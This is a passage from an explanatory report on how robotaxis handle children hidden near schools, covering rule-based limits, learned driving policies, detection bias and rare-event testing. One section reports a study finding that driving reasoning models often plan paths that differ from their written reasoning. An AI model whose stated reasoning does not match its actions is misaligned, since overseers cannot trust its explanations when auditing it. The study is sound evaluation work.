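| 2.5 m/s | Average peak speed of joggers in a laboratory | 0.60 s | 11 mph | 5 mph |
| 4.0 m/s | Fastest jog in a laboratory | 0.38 s | 3 mph | 1 mph |
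| 4.6 m/s | Fastest jaywalker at an intersection | 0.33 s | 1 mph | Under 1 mph |
| 12.4 m/s | Fastest runner | 0.12 s | Cannot move | Cannot move |

None of these figures is specific to children, and the last is roughly Usain Bolt's top speed. A nine-year-old can probably exceed 4 m/s when running freely, though not from a standing start in a narrow gap between cars.

At 17 mph, a car with 1.5 metres of clearance satisfies the formula only if a hidden child comes out at no more than about 1.9 m/s, a fast walk. The NTSB hasn't published the clearance on 24th Street, so the formula can't show whether the Waymo was going too fast. But it does make the argument about caution more specific, by asking whether a driver outside a school at drop-off time may assume that hidden children will walk.

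The formula is strict in that it rules out even a gentle frontal collision and does not account for the chance that the child will get clear of the car, as the Santa Monica girl nearly did. A regulator who accepted a small risk of a low-speed impact could permit higher speeds. If the car moves over to give another metre of clearance, the limit for a child moving at 2.5 m/s rises from 11 to 25 mph, assuming hard braking and enough room on the other side.

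Applying the worst case everywhere would make driving impractical. On a residential street lined with parked cars, a child could be behind any of them. A car that had to allow for a child running out at 4 m/s would take more than five minutes to drive 400 metres, compared with 36 seconds at 25 mph, and a car that had to allow for someone running at a sprinter's speed could not set off.

A sensible rule would use a higher speed for children where they are likely to run. It might set u to 2.5 m/s on streets next to a school during drop-off and pick-up, and to walking speed elsewhere. With hard braking and the same clearance, the 2.5 m/s setting would have limited the Waymo to about 11 mph. The rule would be easy to write, but officials would have to decide which streets and hours it covers, and a child can run out just outside those streets or hours.

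### When rules conflict

Giving more room to what may be a child may mean crossing a lane line, which another rule forbids. Engineers at nuTonomy developed rulebooks to settle such conflicts. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority, each with a measure of how badly an outcome violates it (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019, *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*). The ranking lets the software break a lower-priority rule to satisfy a higher one.

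*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives typical rules, such as keeping clear of pedestrians, staying in the lane, obeying the speed limit and reaching the destination. Suppose the highest-ranked rule requires enough clearance for a child moving at 2.5 m/s, the second requires the car to stay in its lane, and the third requires it to make progress. A car beside the queue could stay in its lane at 17 mph, move a metre over the line at 17 mph, or stay in its lane at 10 mph. Under these rules it would take the last option, which only delays it. If progress ranked above lane-keeping, the car would move over instead.

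Two rules may also have equal priority, or may not be ranked against each other. If unranked rules conflict, the engineers need something beyond the rulebook to decide what the car should do.

A strict ranking can also keep a car from driving at all. If the highest rule is to minimise any risk to pedestrians, staying parked ranks above moving, whatever the lower rules require. Engineers avoid this by writing a threshold into the rule, such as a sufficient clearance, but they then have to decide again how much risk is reasonable, which they can't work out from physics. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls RSS's distinction between assertive and aggressive driving a social one, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

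### Perception and context

A perfect rule can still produce a bad decision if its information is wrong. In Tempe, Uber's software repeatedly predicted that the woman would stay out of the SUV's path, and a safe-distance rule using the same predictions would have indicated no danger until it was too late. According to the working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception or prediction, or guarantee the safety of the whole system. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing separately, and want at least two independent subsystems capable of detecting each object. That helps if a camera misses a visible child, but no sensor on the car can reliably detect a child behind a Suburban, so the software must recognise that the Suburban hides part of the road.

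Context is harder to write down. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the example of a driver who sees a ball roll into the street and infers that a child may follow. An engineer can easily add a rule about balls, but a dropped scooter, an ice-cream van or an open car door may also be a clue, and each means something different outside a school at 8:30 than in an empty car park. Ten yes-or-no clues have 1,024 combinations. A crossing guard who raises her hand may be telling the driver to stop or the children to wait, depending on which way she is facing. Yu and colleagues call rule-based systems brittle partly because rules and exceptions keep multiplying in open traffic.

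But engineers don't necessarily need a rule for every clue. If the car passes a school slowly enough to stop for a running child, it can stop for one who follows a ball, even if its software can't recognize the ball. School-zone speed limits work the same way. Driving slowly wastes some time when no children are about, and it doesn't help with the crossing guard, whose signal the car has to interpret.

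### What defenders can claim

The best argument for written rules is that people can inspect and correct them. If a reviewer thinks the assumed speed of a hidden child is too low, she can change one number and calculate the effect on every street. *Slow Down, Move Over* extends the checking from equations to a simulated car. It translates the formal model into Python code in a way that preserves the safety proof, then monitors the car for any disagreement with the model.

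Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that test mileage is a poor substitute for proof. They estimate that a developer would need about 30 billion miles to demonstrate a thousandfold improvement on the human rate of about one fatality per million hours of driving, and would have to start again after changing the software. This is a good argument against relying on mileage alone, but even with proofs, engineers still need road data to find out whether the sensors work and whether people behave as the rules assume.

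Rules can also limit a policy that a machine has learned. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* claims that a car with any driving policy will never cause an accident if RSS is applied to it. For a hidden child, the limit could simply be a maximum speed from the formula above, whatever speed the learned policy outputs. Mobileye's claim is weaker than it sounds, because RSS defines who causes an accident. Under a permissive assumption about hidden pedestrians, a car could hit a child at 20 mph and not be the cause by that definition.

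### Rules against learned planners

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues knew of few successes in training software to estimate the long-term value of an action in traffic, where many road users affect one another. They expected such training to work better if the software chose among named manoeuvres instead of steering and acceleration commands, and if the safety rules excluded dangerous choices.

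Nine years later, Yu and colleagues write that both complex rule-based systems and purely data-driven models are often too rigid for driving that depends on common sense, traffic law and other people's intentions.

Simulation is the obvious way to compare the two, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator may predict one policy's accident rate correctly and still be wrong about another's. The second policy may do something odd that confuses human drivers in a way nobody has modelled. Children also rarely run out in ordinary traffic, so a test using only such traffic would barely measure how a policy responds to them. And if the score rewards progress along the route, a planner that slows beside every school queue will lose points whenever no child appears.

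## Checking a driving policy learned from data

Training adjusts millions or even billions of numbers in a learned policy until it drives well by some measure. No single number represents caution near schools or the assumed speed of a hidden child, so a reviewer can't look up either one in the code. The reviewer has to judge the policy by how engineers trained it and how it behaves.

### How a policy learns to drive

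The most direct method is imitation. Engineers record people driving, then adjust the policy until its path in each recorded situation is close to the driver's. This saves them from having to define good driving, but the policy also copies the drivers' bad habits.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error instead. The policy drives in a simulator, where it earns points for progress and loses them for collisions or harsh braking, and training makes the higher-scoring choices more likely. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without any recordings of human driving (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). In simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. Collisions with simulated children harm no one, but the policy learns only about the kinds of children that engineers put in the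 simulator.

Either method can train one part of the system or all of it. In end-to-end learning, a single model takes in camera images and outputs a path. It may use clues that no engineer specified, such as the position of a crossing guard's arm, which a separate perception stage might leave out by labeling her "pedestrian, standing". But when the car makes a mistake, it is harder to tell whether the model failed to detect something or chose a bad path.

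### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar places

A policy that imitates human drivers can compound its own errors, which engineers can easily miss if they test only on recordings. If the policy steers slightly too far to the right, the next camera image is a little unfamiliar because the recorded drivers seldom went there. The policy is then more likely to make another error, which takes the car even further from the situations in its training data.

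Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let T be the number of decisions on a drive and ε the chance of a wrong one in situations like those in the recordings. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car somewhere so unfamiliar that every later decision is wrong too. A first mistake at the start then costs T wrong decisions, one at the next step costs T − 1, and so on. Each has a probability of at most ε, so the expected number of wrong decisions is at most:

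ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

This worst case grows roughly with the square of T, and Ross and Bagnell give the simpler limit εT². A policy that makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong would make 0.01 mistakes on average over ten seconds if it always recovered at once, but about 0.5 in the worst case. Over 20 seconds, the first figure doubles to 0.02 and the worst case quadruples to about 2.

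Real driving is usually more forgiving, because a car that is slightly off centre can steer back, and engineers can train it to do so. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia mounted cameras to the left and right of the middle one. These showed the road as it would look from an off-centre car, and the researchers paired each view with the steering needed to return to the centre.

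A more general remedy is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. The learned policy drives, an expert marks what it should have done in the situations it reached, and engineers add these corrections to the training data. If the policy can recover quickly from a mistake, total error then grows in proportion to T instead of its square. But the method requires letting an unfinished policy make mistakes, which is safer in a simulator than on a real street.

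Compounding error hardly matters in the last second before a collision, when the car has time for only about ten decisions. It matters more on the approach, because the policy may drift to a higher speed than the recorded drivers used. If a child then appears, the policy has to respond to a situation that its training data don't cover.

### Learning the wrong cause

A recording shows what a driver did but not why. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine give the example of a car with a dashboard indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. A policy that can see the indicator learns to predict braking from the light. It does very well on recordings without detecting the pedestrian in the road. When the policy drives on its own, nobody brakes first, so the light stays off and the car doesn't stop. A policy that cannot see the dashboard would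 drive better, so giving a policy more information can make it drive worse.

The car's own motion can mislead a policy in the same way. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) describes cars that stopped and never set off again. In the recordings, a stationary car was nearly always still stationary a moment later, so the policy had learned to keep a stopped car stopped. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale at Waymo dealt with a related problem in *ChauffeurNet* (2018). Their policy could do well in training by continuing the car's past motion, so they hid most of that motion in half the training examples.

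On a school street, the false cause might be a crossing guard's bright vest. If most of the recorded drivers who slowed down near schools also passed a guard, the policy could learn to slow for vests. It would seem safe in every test with a guard present, but would drive past a queue like the one on 24th Street at its usual speed if the guard was round the corner. A reviewer can check for this by changing one clue at a time. Removing the guard while children remain on the pavement should make little difference to the car's speed.

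### Few near misses to copy

Emergencies are so rare that even large collections of recordings contain few of them. If a driver has to brake hard for a child once every 200,000 miles, which is only a guess, 100,000 miles of driving will contain half an example on average. ChauffeurNet reports that plain imitation wasn't enough even with 30 million training examples, equivalent to about 60 days of continuous driving. The researchers added artificial examples in which the car had started to go wrong, and penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

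The few emergencies in the data also have little effect on the policy, because training usually aims to reduce average error. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains that this favours common, simple situations. Suppose one recording in 1,000 shows a school at drop-off time, and the policy drives past the school 5 mph too fast every time. Averaged over the next five seconds and all the recordings, this adds less than 6 millimetres to the error in the car's predicted position, too little for an engineer comparing two policies on average error to notice.

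SAIL, which predicts where other road users will go, gives more attention to unusual cases. It identifies them by how hard they are to predict, how close they come to a collision and how complicated the movements are. On the hardest 1% of cases, it reduced prediction error by up to 28.8% compared with earlier methods. But a queue of cars standing at a stop sign is easy to predict and nowhere near a collision, so SAIL might well not have identified the scene on 24th Street as unusual until the girl appeared.

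Practice in simulation can partly make up for the shortage of emergencies in recorded driving. Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a Waymo policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving, then added reinforcement learning with simple rewards. Imitation alone did well in easy situations that the recordings covered. Adding reinforcement learning reduced failures in the most challenging situations by over 38%, though more than half of the failures remained.

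### Can a policy learn to slow down near a school?

Anticipation may be easier to imitate than emergency braking. A driver may never have to brake hard for a child, but she may pass a school every day. Each time she slows down there, she provides an example of anticipation, whether or not a child runs out. The policy can learn that people drive slowly past crossing guards and children with school bags without having any concept of a hidden child.

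Trial and error can also produce cautious behaviour that nobody programmed. In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Isele and colleagues (2018) used a simple simulator to train a policy at intersections where the view was blocked. The policy learned to creep forward to see more before crossing. The researchers reported that their policies generalised only to a limited extent to other intersections.

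A policy trained by imitation learns to drive like the people in the recordings, who may not be careful enough. Engineers could select recordings of more cautious drivers, but they would then have to decide which speeds count as cautious, much as they would when writing a rule.

Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty. A simulated car learns to slow beside a queue only if children sometimes run out from it, but if they run out too often, the car may crawl past every parked van. The simulator's design then determines how much risk the car accepts, and a reviewer is less likely to find that choice there than in a written speed limit.

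None of this research establishes whether a learned policy now on the road anticipates children near schools. Operators could test this with data they already have, by comparing their cars' speeds on the same street at 8:30 on a school day and at 8:30 on a Sunday, leaving out cars slowed by traffic. If the speeds differ only where the legal limit changes, the policy is probably responding to signs rather than anticipating children. Operators should also report the speeds of the fastest tenth of passes, since a low average can hide a few fast ones.

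### Detecting children

A car has to detect a child as an obstacle to brake for her, and has to recognise her as a child to take extra care. Martim Brandao tested 24 leading detection methods in *Age and Gender Bias in Pedestrian Detection Algorithms* (2019) and found that all of them missed children more often than adults. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in a study later titled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, labelled people in public collections of street images by age and tested eight deep-learning detectors on the images. The share of children that the detectors missed was about 20 percentage points higher than the share of adults.

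One likely reason is that children are smaller. A 1.35-metre nine-year-old looks about a fifth shorter in an image than a 1.7-metre adult at the same distance. Children may also appear less often in the training images. Size should matter less at six metres, where even a small child fills much of the picture, but at that range only a shoulder or a foot may be visible at first.

These results don't transfer directly to a robotaxi, because the detectors worked from single camera images. Waymo's cars also have radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and they track people over time. Lidar can detect something solid entering the road even if the software can't tell that it is a child.

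More sensors don't necessarily solve the problem, though. Sam Biddle's *Cruise Knew Its Self-Driving Cars Had Problems Recognizing Children* (The Intercept, 2023) describes internal documents from the robotaxi company Cruise. According to the documents, its cars might not take additional care around children. In one test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still struck it with a side mirror at 28 mph. Cruise denied that its cars failed to detect children or take appropriate care around them. It has since stopped running robotaxis.

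It is unclear whether newer systems have closed the gap, since robotaxi operators do not appear to publish detection rates by age. Waymo's statement that its car detected the Santa Monica girl as soon as she began to emerge is encouraging, but it describes one child and comes from the company. A reviewer should ask how often the system misses partly hidden children and adults, and how long it takes to detect each group once they come into view. At 17 mph, a car travels another 0.76 metres for every extra tenth of a second that detection takes.

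### Models that write out their reasoning

A policy trained only on driving has to learn from scratch what a school is. A vision-language model, trained on large amounts of text and images, starts with a good deal of general knowledge about schools and children. A reasoning model for driving uses a vision-language model to write out a chain of reasoning before producing a path. For 24th Street, it might write that school is about to start, that the queue could hide a child and that the car should slow down. Yu and colleagues want this kind of reasoning to coordinate the other parts of the driving system. A reviewer could also check whether the text mentions a hidden child.

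A model's written reasoning is of limited use if the car then does something else. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested how often this happens. They recorded 1,000 unusual scenes over two years in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. The nine-second scenes include construction zones, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at high speed. Each model received camera images, the car's recent path and an instruction, such as to overtake a truck, and then planned the next five seconds of driving.

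To measure agreement, the researchers divided the five seconds into the first three and the last two. A small language model identified the steering and acceleration described in the text for each period, giving four actions per scene. Separate software worked out the corresponding four actions from the planned path. If the text described slowing down and steering slightly left but the path went straight ahead at constant speed, both actions counted as mismatches.

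The table gives the results for all ten models. The planning score runs from 0 for a crash to 10 for a path like the human driver's. The last column covers scenes where the text and the path disagreed, and gives the share in which the text described the better plan, leaving out ties.

| Model | All four actions agree | Planning score | Text better than path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 76% |
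| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 68% |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 3.57 | 85% |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 86% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 46% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 38% |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 80% |

Full agreement is a strict test, because a scene fails if even one of its four actions doesn't match. OneVL carried out 77% of the individual actions in its text but all four in only 39% of scenes. Some mismatches may be matters of degree. When the researchers also accepted the classifier's second choice, Alpamayo 2's agreement on individual actions rose from 56% to 67%, which still left a third in disagreement.

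For eight of the ten models, the plan described in the text was usually better than the path the model produced. When Wagner and colleagues used a simple model of the car's motion to convert the written actions into a path, those eight planned better. The other two, Nvidia's Alpamayo models, had the best paths of their own in the test, and these were better than their written plans.

The researchers also removed the reasoning from four of the driving models. This changed their planning scores by at most 0.16, and three of the four improved slightly. When the researchers made the text in the Alpamayo models increasingly random until it was nonsense, the paths remained largely sensible. The path evidently depends only weakly on the text.

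Wagner and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for auditing than people assume, because it often contains a good plan. That seems too generous for an accident investigation. An investigator wants to know why the car drove at 17 mph, and a sensible paragraph about children doesn't explain the speed if the path would have been much the same without that paragraph.

The study also provides little evidence about a child who runs out, because none of its main scene types involves a pedestrian running into the road and the crashes in its scoring system are rear-end collisions and collisions with fixed objects. The scoring priorities are the wrong way round for driving past a school. A path that resembles the human driver's but at the wrong speed can score up to 7, while a safe path that ignores the instruction can score no more than 4.

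### Reasoning during training or on the road

Written reasoning may be more useful in training than while the car is driving. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20,000 clips of unusual driving from Motional's fleet, each 20 seconds long. Each clip's labels describe where things are, explain the recorded car's decision and rate alternative actions as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. An AI model drafted the labels, and human experts checked the decisions and alternatives.

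The researchers trained the same driving model with and without these labels. Adding all three kinds raised its planning score from 64.98 to 73.09 out of 100 and reduced the average error in its predicted position from 1.94 to 1.56 metres. The model generated no reasoning during testing, so the labels improved the fast policy itself. This is some of the better evidence that a policy can learn to use context without a written rule for each clue.

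The evaluation is weaker evidence about driving near schools. Collisions and leaving the road reduce the score heavily, but half of the remainder depends on matching the recorded driving and another 30% on progress. If the recorded car passed a school too fast, a more careful policy would lose points on both. Clips qualified only if something unusual had made the recorded car change its behaviour, so a school queue that the car passed at a steady speed would not be included. The AI model that drafted the explanations was also given what the car did next, so its explanations may include reasons that played no part in the decision.

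Neither study can detect compounding error, because both score a single plan from a recorded situation, and that plan never affects the situations the car faces later. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests in which the policy's own actions determine what happens next.

They also tested a version that wrote out its reasoning before planning. It took 1.71 seconds per plan, compared with 0.20 seconds for the version that went straight to a path, and scored slightly lower (70.23 against 70.91). Nvidia reports a much shorter delay of 99 milliseconds for the earlier Alpamayo-R1 in road tests. The table converts these times into distance travelled at the Santa Monica car's speed.

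| System | Time to produce a path | Distance covered at 17 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1, according to Nvidia | 0.10 s | 0.8 m |
| Huang and colleagues' model, path only | 0.20 s | 1.5 m |
| The same type of model, writing its reasoning first | 1.71 s | 13.0 m |

On the earlier guesses, the girl came into view 5.4 to 8.8 metres ahead, so a car at a steady 17 mph would have reached her in 0.7 to 1.2 seconds. The slowest system would still have been writing. Even the 0.20-second version could take up to 0.40 seconds to respond if she appeared just after it had started on a new plan, and sensing and braking add to that. (Huang and colleagues used a powerful workstation processor, and a car's computer may be faster or slower.)

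Reasoning models are better suited to anticipating hazards than to reacting to them. A delay of nearly two seconds is acceptable for recognising a school, which is usually in view for much longer. A model with that delay could have detected the children and the crossing guard when the Waymo dropped off its passenger, and slowed the car before it reached the queue.

### Fast policy, slow model and rule-based check

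Developers already divide the work this way. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes a fast component that combines data from cameras, lidar and radar, and a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire. Both feed a third component, which predicts what other road users will do and generates a path. Another layer checks the path before the car follows it.

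Nvidia's driver-assistance system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA combines two complete driving systems, an end-to-end learned policy and a conventional system that provides safety limits. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in January 2026 that an evaluator uses the learned policy when it rates the result as very likely to be safe, and otherwise uses the conventional system. Nvidia presents its openly released Alpamayo models mainly as a means of training smaller models that run in cars, so the results from Karlsruhe may not apply to the cars.

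In Mobileye's "primary, guardian, fallback" arrangement, the primary system makes a proposal, the guardian checks it, and the fallback takes over if the guardian rejects it. Mobileye also applies its formal safety rules to the driving policy. In early 2026 it presented a slower vision-language model that provides guidance to the planner in complicated scenes, while faster components handle urgent safety decisions.

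In *HERMES*, Tang, You and colleagues (2026) describe in more detail how a slow model can advise a fast policy. A large model in a data centre describes hazards, including blocked views, and recommends how cautiously to drive. A smaller model combines this advice with camera images and the car's recent movements to plan a path. It outperformed other recent methods on a collection of unusual scenes, but the researchers had prepared the advice beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advice would reach a moving car in time.

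The slow model, the fast policy and the rule-based check can all fail to protect a hidden child in the same situation. Suppose the slow model fails to recognise the school drop-off and the fast policy continues at 17 mph. The rule-based check may allow that speed too, unless its rules account for hidden children who may run into the road. The car could then react only once a child appears.

Reviewers can test how much each component adds by making the components fail one at a time. They could delay the slow model's advice by two seconds, or have it describe the school as an office, and see whether the car still slows down. They could also have the fast policy propose a path straight through a visible child and measure how long the check takes to reject it and start braking. A check that works but takes half a second would be too slow for most of the distances considered here.

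### The allegations about Tesla in school zones

A posted speed limit should be among the easiest rules to check, no matter which policy proposes the speed. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. The *ODI Resume* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles with the automated driving system engaged. It lists one complaint, three social media reports, and no crashes or injuries.

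This is not yet a formal defect investigation. Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) reports that NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition. The article describes the evidence as three videos and four recorded incidents, but the agency's total of four already includes the three social media reports.

NHTSA has neither confirmed the allegations nor suggested a cause. If cars did exceed the limits, the cause could be an outdated map, a missed sign, an error about when the limit applies, behaviour learned from human drivers, or a deliberate setting. Each would need a different repair. To identify the cause, investigators would need the limit each car's software was using at the time, the speed the policy proposed, and a record of whether any check was supposed to reduce that speed.

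## Searching for rare events and checking the repairs

Much of the long tail consists of events that nobody has thought to look for, so reviewers can't check for them the way they check a robotaxi against a posted speed limit. Engineers can estimate how often such events will turn up and search for them in several ways. When they find one, they usually change the software. Checking whether the change worked has been harder than Waymo expected.

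### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Suppose an operator lists every event that its ADS handled badly and sorts the events by kind. If the list has 1,000 events and 200 of them are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next event added to the list will be of a new kind is about 200/1,000, or 20%. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

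This works because a surprise picked at random from the list can stand in for the next one on the road. There is a 20% chance that it is one of the 200 singles, in which case the other 999 surprises include none of its kind. In general, if n of N surprises are of a kind seen only once, the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is about n/N.

Even if engineers perfectly repaired every kind of surprise on the list, the same 20% or so of surprises would remain. If the 1,000 surprises took 10 million miles to collect, one of an unlisted kind would occur about every 50,000 miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would meet about 80 of these a week.

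The estimate depends heavily on how analysts sort the events. Few kinds will appear only once if they file every child under "pedestrian in road", but many more will if they separate children who come out of queuing cars from children who come out from behind parked ones. A reviewer should therefore make the operator fix its categories before counting. The estimate also assumes that future surprises come from the same source as past ones, so it no longer holds when the fleet enters a new city or receives new software. Because it counts a plastic bag and a child equally, the operator should make a separate estimate for events that could injure someone.

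### Koopman's heavy tail

In "The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling" (2018), Koopman argued that fixing surprises one at a time may hardly improve safety if they come from a great many rare kinds rather than a few fairly common ones. The table compares two invented fleets that start with the same number of surprises.

| | Ten common kinds | 100,000 rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises per million miles at the start | 100 | 100 |
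| How often each kind occurs | Every 100,000 miles | Every billion miles |
| Kinds seen in the first million miles | All 10 | About 100 |
| Surprises in the next million miles, if every repair works | Almost none | 99.9 |

The engineers facing 100,000 rare kinds of surprise make ten times as many repairs but reduce surprises by only a tenth of 1%. Their fleet would need to drive about 690 million miles to halve the rate of surprises, which would take more than three years at four million miles a week. Engineers can use the Good-Turing estimate to distinguish the two fleets early, because nearly every surprise on the second fleet's list would be the only one of its kind.

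Real fleets presumably fall somewhere in between, with some common problems that engineers fix early and many rarer ones that remain. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo are more optimistic than Koopman. They write that after more than ten years of road testing, their collection of urgent situations caused by other road users converges on a representative set. An outsider could test this if Waymo published how many new kinds of situation it added each year and how many miles it drove to find them.

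People who favour learned policies argue that a policy can apply what it learns from one event to others, so it doesn't need 100,000 separate repairs. In the second fleet, if each repair also fixed 99 related kinds of event, halving the rate would take about 7 million miles instead of 690 million. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many kinds of event one repair can fix.

### How far does learning spread?

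In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that it spreads well. They tested Nvidia's Alpamayo R1 in closed loop, meaning that its actions determined what happened next in the simulator. The scenes contained complex intersections, cyclists, uncommon vehicles or work zones.

| Training given to Alpamayo R1 | Collision rate | Driving score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
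| No extra training | 58.8% | 0.53 |
| 10,000 randomly chosen driving examples | 11.1% | 0.72 |
| The same, plus various sets of long-tail examples | 0% to 5.6% | 0.74 to 0.76 |

Most of the improvement came from training on driving that was not chosen for being unusual, as we would expect if learning from one kind of event helps with others. But the extra training may also have helped the model adapt to the simulator, which would improve its results without making it better at rare events.

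The test was also very small. The percentages fit 18 scenes: eight at intersections, six with uncommon vehicles, two with cyclists and two in work zones. If so, 11.1% is two collisions and 5.6% is one, so the benefit of adding long-tail examples depends on one or two scenes. No category covered pedestrians.

A much larger test gave less encouraging results. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) turned dashcam videos of American roadworks into simulated scenes, then tested planners trained on a million examples of ordinary driving. The results come from 2,201 scenes in 17 cities, in which other road users repeated their recorded movements.

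| Planner | Score out of 100 | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| PlanTF (learned) | 17.7 | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 24.0 | 51.8% |
| Pluto (learned) | 32.7 | 10.5% |
| PDM-Closed (written rules) | 53.0 | 2.2% |
| Pluto with a rule-based safety mechanism | 57.5 | 4.7% |

The rule-based planner scored at least 20 points higher than every purely learned one. PlanTF had few collisions partly because it made little progress. None of the five planners did well, and poor perception can't explain this because the simulator gave them the exact position of everything. They often failed to change lanes where cones required it.

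These experiments don't necessarily contradict each other. The learned planners in Dash2Sim were trained only on driving logs, whereas Alpamayo builds on a model trained more broadly on text and images. The correct response also differs between events. A car should brake for a child, a deer or a fallen ladder, so training on one may well help with the others. In a work zone, the car may have to cross a line it normally must not cross, so ordinary driving teaches it the wrong habit.

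Koopman makes a similar point about school buses in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. A stop sign on the side of a bus, or in a crossing guard's hand, means something different from one on a post. He expects a system trained end to end to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules. On this view, a car is more likely to learn to brake for a child who runs into the road than to learn the rules for a stopped school bus.

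### Searching the fleet's own records

Operators already have millions of miles of recordings. Engineers can search them for hard braking, close passes, requests for remote assistance and moments when another road user did something the software had rated unlikely. They can then replay these events to see how a new software version would respond.

But a search for hard braking misses mistakes made while driving smoothly. A car may slow for a school bus and then drive gently past it without coming near a collision. Waymo found one such case through its own monitoring in September 2025. Many of the others were found because Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them. In Atlanta, Koopman notes, cases were reported only if somebody noticed them.

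An ordinary search will also miss cases where a car passes a hidden gap too fast to stop for a child, but no child runs out. At 25 mph, for example, the car may have had no chance of stopping, yet the recording shows an uneventful drive. Operators could look for these cases by applying the rule for hidden gaps to their recordings. For every obstruction near a school, they would calculate whether the car could have stopped for a child who came out at 2.5 m/s, then list the passes where it couldn't. This would give thousands of examples of poor anticipation without waiting for a child to run out.

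### Test tracks and child dummies

Engineers can test a robotaxi with a child dummy at different speeds and in different light, as they test cars with automatic emergency braking. This is the best way to find out whether a car reacts as quickly as its makers claim.

Each run takes time to set up, so tests include few runs. If a car avoids the dummy in 50 runs out of 50, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. A track also lacks most of the clues that a careful driver uses, such as a crossing guard or other children. As a result, a car may fail to slow for a lone dummy because it relies on those clues, or brake well for the dummy but still approach a real school too fast.

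Staged tests with school buses have a similar weakness. School Transportation News reported that two or three more violations followed a four-hour session with seven buses in a parking lot. In a parking lot, a car can record the lights and stop arms from many angles, but it doesn't encounter four other drivers going past the bus.

### Making danger more common

Simulation is cheaper, but a simulator that copies ordinary traffic produces as few emergencies as road recordings contain. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng call this scarcity the "curse of rarity". It makes a learning algorithm's estimates unstable.

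*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023) deals with this by making simulated traffic more dangerous in a controlled way. The surrounding vehicles mostly behave normally, but at critical moments a neural network decides whether one of them should do something risky, such as cut in. The researchers trained this network only on the safety-critical moments, after removing the uneventful ones in between.

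Engineers who make danger more common in a simulation then have to correct for it. Suppose a child runs out from a queue once in every 100,000 times a car passes, and the car hits the child one time in ten. An ordinary simulation would need 100 million passes to produce about 100 collisions. If the engineers make a child run out once in 100 passes, they get about 100 collisions from only 100,000 passes. Because children now run out 1,000 times too often, the engineers count each collision as one-thousandth of a collision. Both methods give a rate of one collision per million passes.

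Feng and colleagues tried their method with a real automated car on test tracks, adding simulated traffic to what the car perceived. They report that the method makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. This could greatly reduce the mileage needed to estimate a crash rate.

The correction is only as accurate as the assumed frequency. If children near a particular school actually run out once in 10,000 passes, ten times the assumed frequency, the true collision rate is also ten times the estimate. The experiment simulated only vehicle traffic, so testing for children would require a separate model of when and how they run. The method reduces the testing needed for known dangers, but it can't find kinds of events that its simulator can't produce.

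### Generated scenes

Generative models can produce events that no fleet has recorded. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a world model, which generates a scene and changes it in response to what the car does. It builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can describe the scene they want in words, and Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant.

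A generated scene of five cars waiting at a stop sign is a more useful test than a tornado, although the tornado makes a better demonstration. Somebody still has to think of requesting the stop-sign scene. The model also doesn't estimate how often such an event happens, so researchers can't convert a car's success rate in generated scenes into a crash rate without other data.

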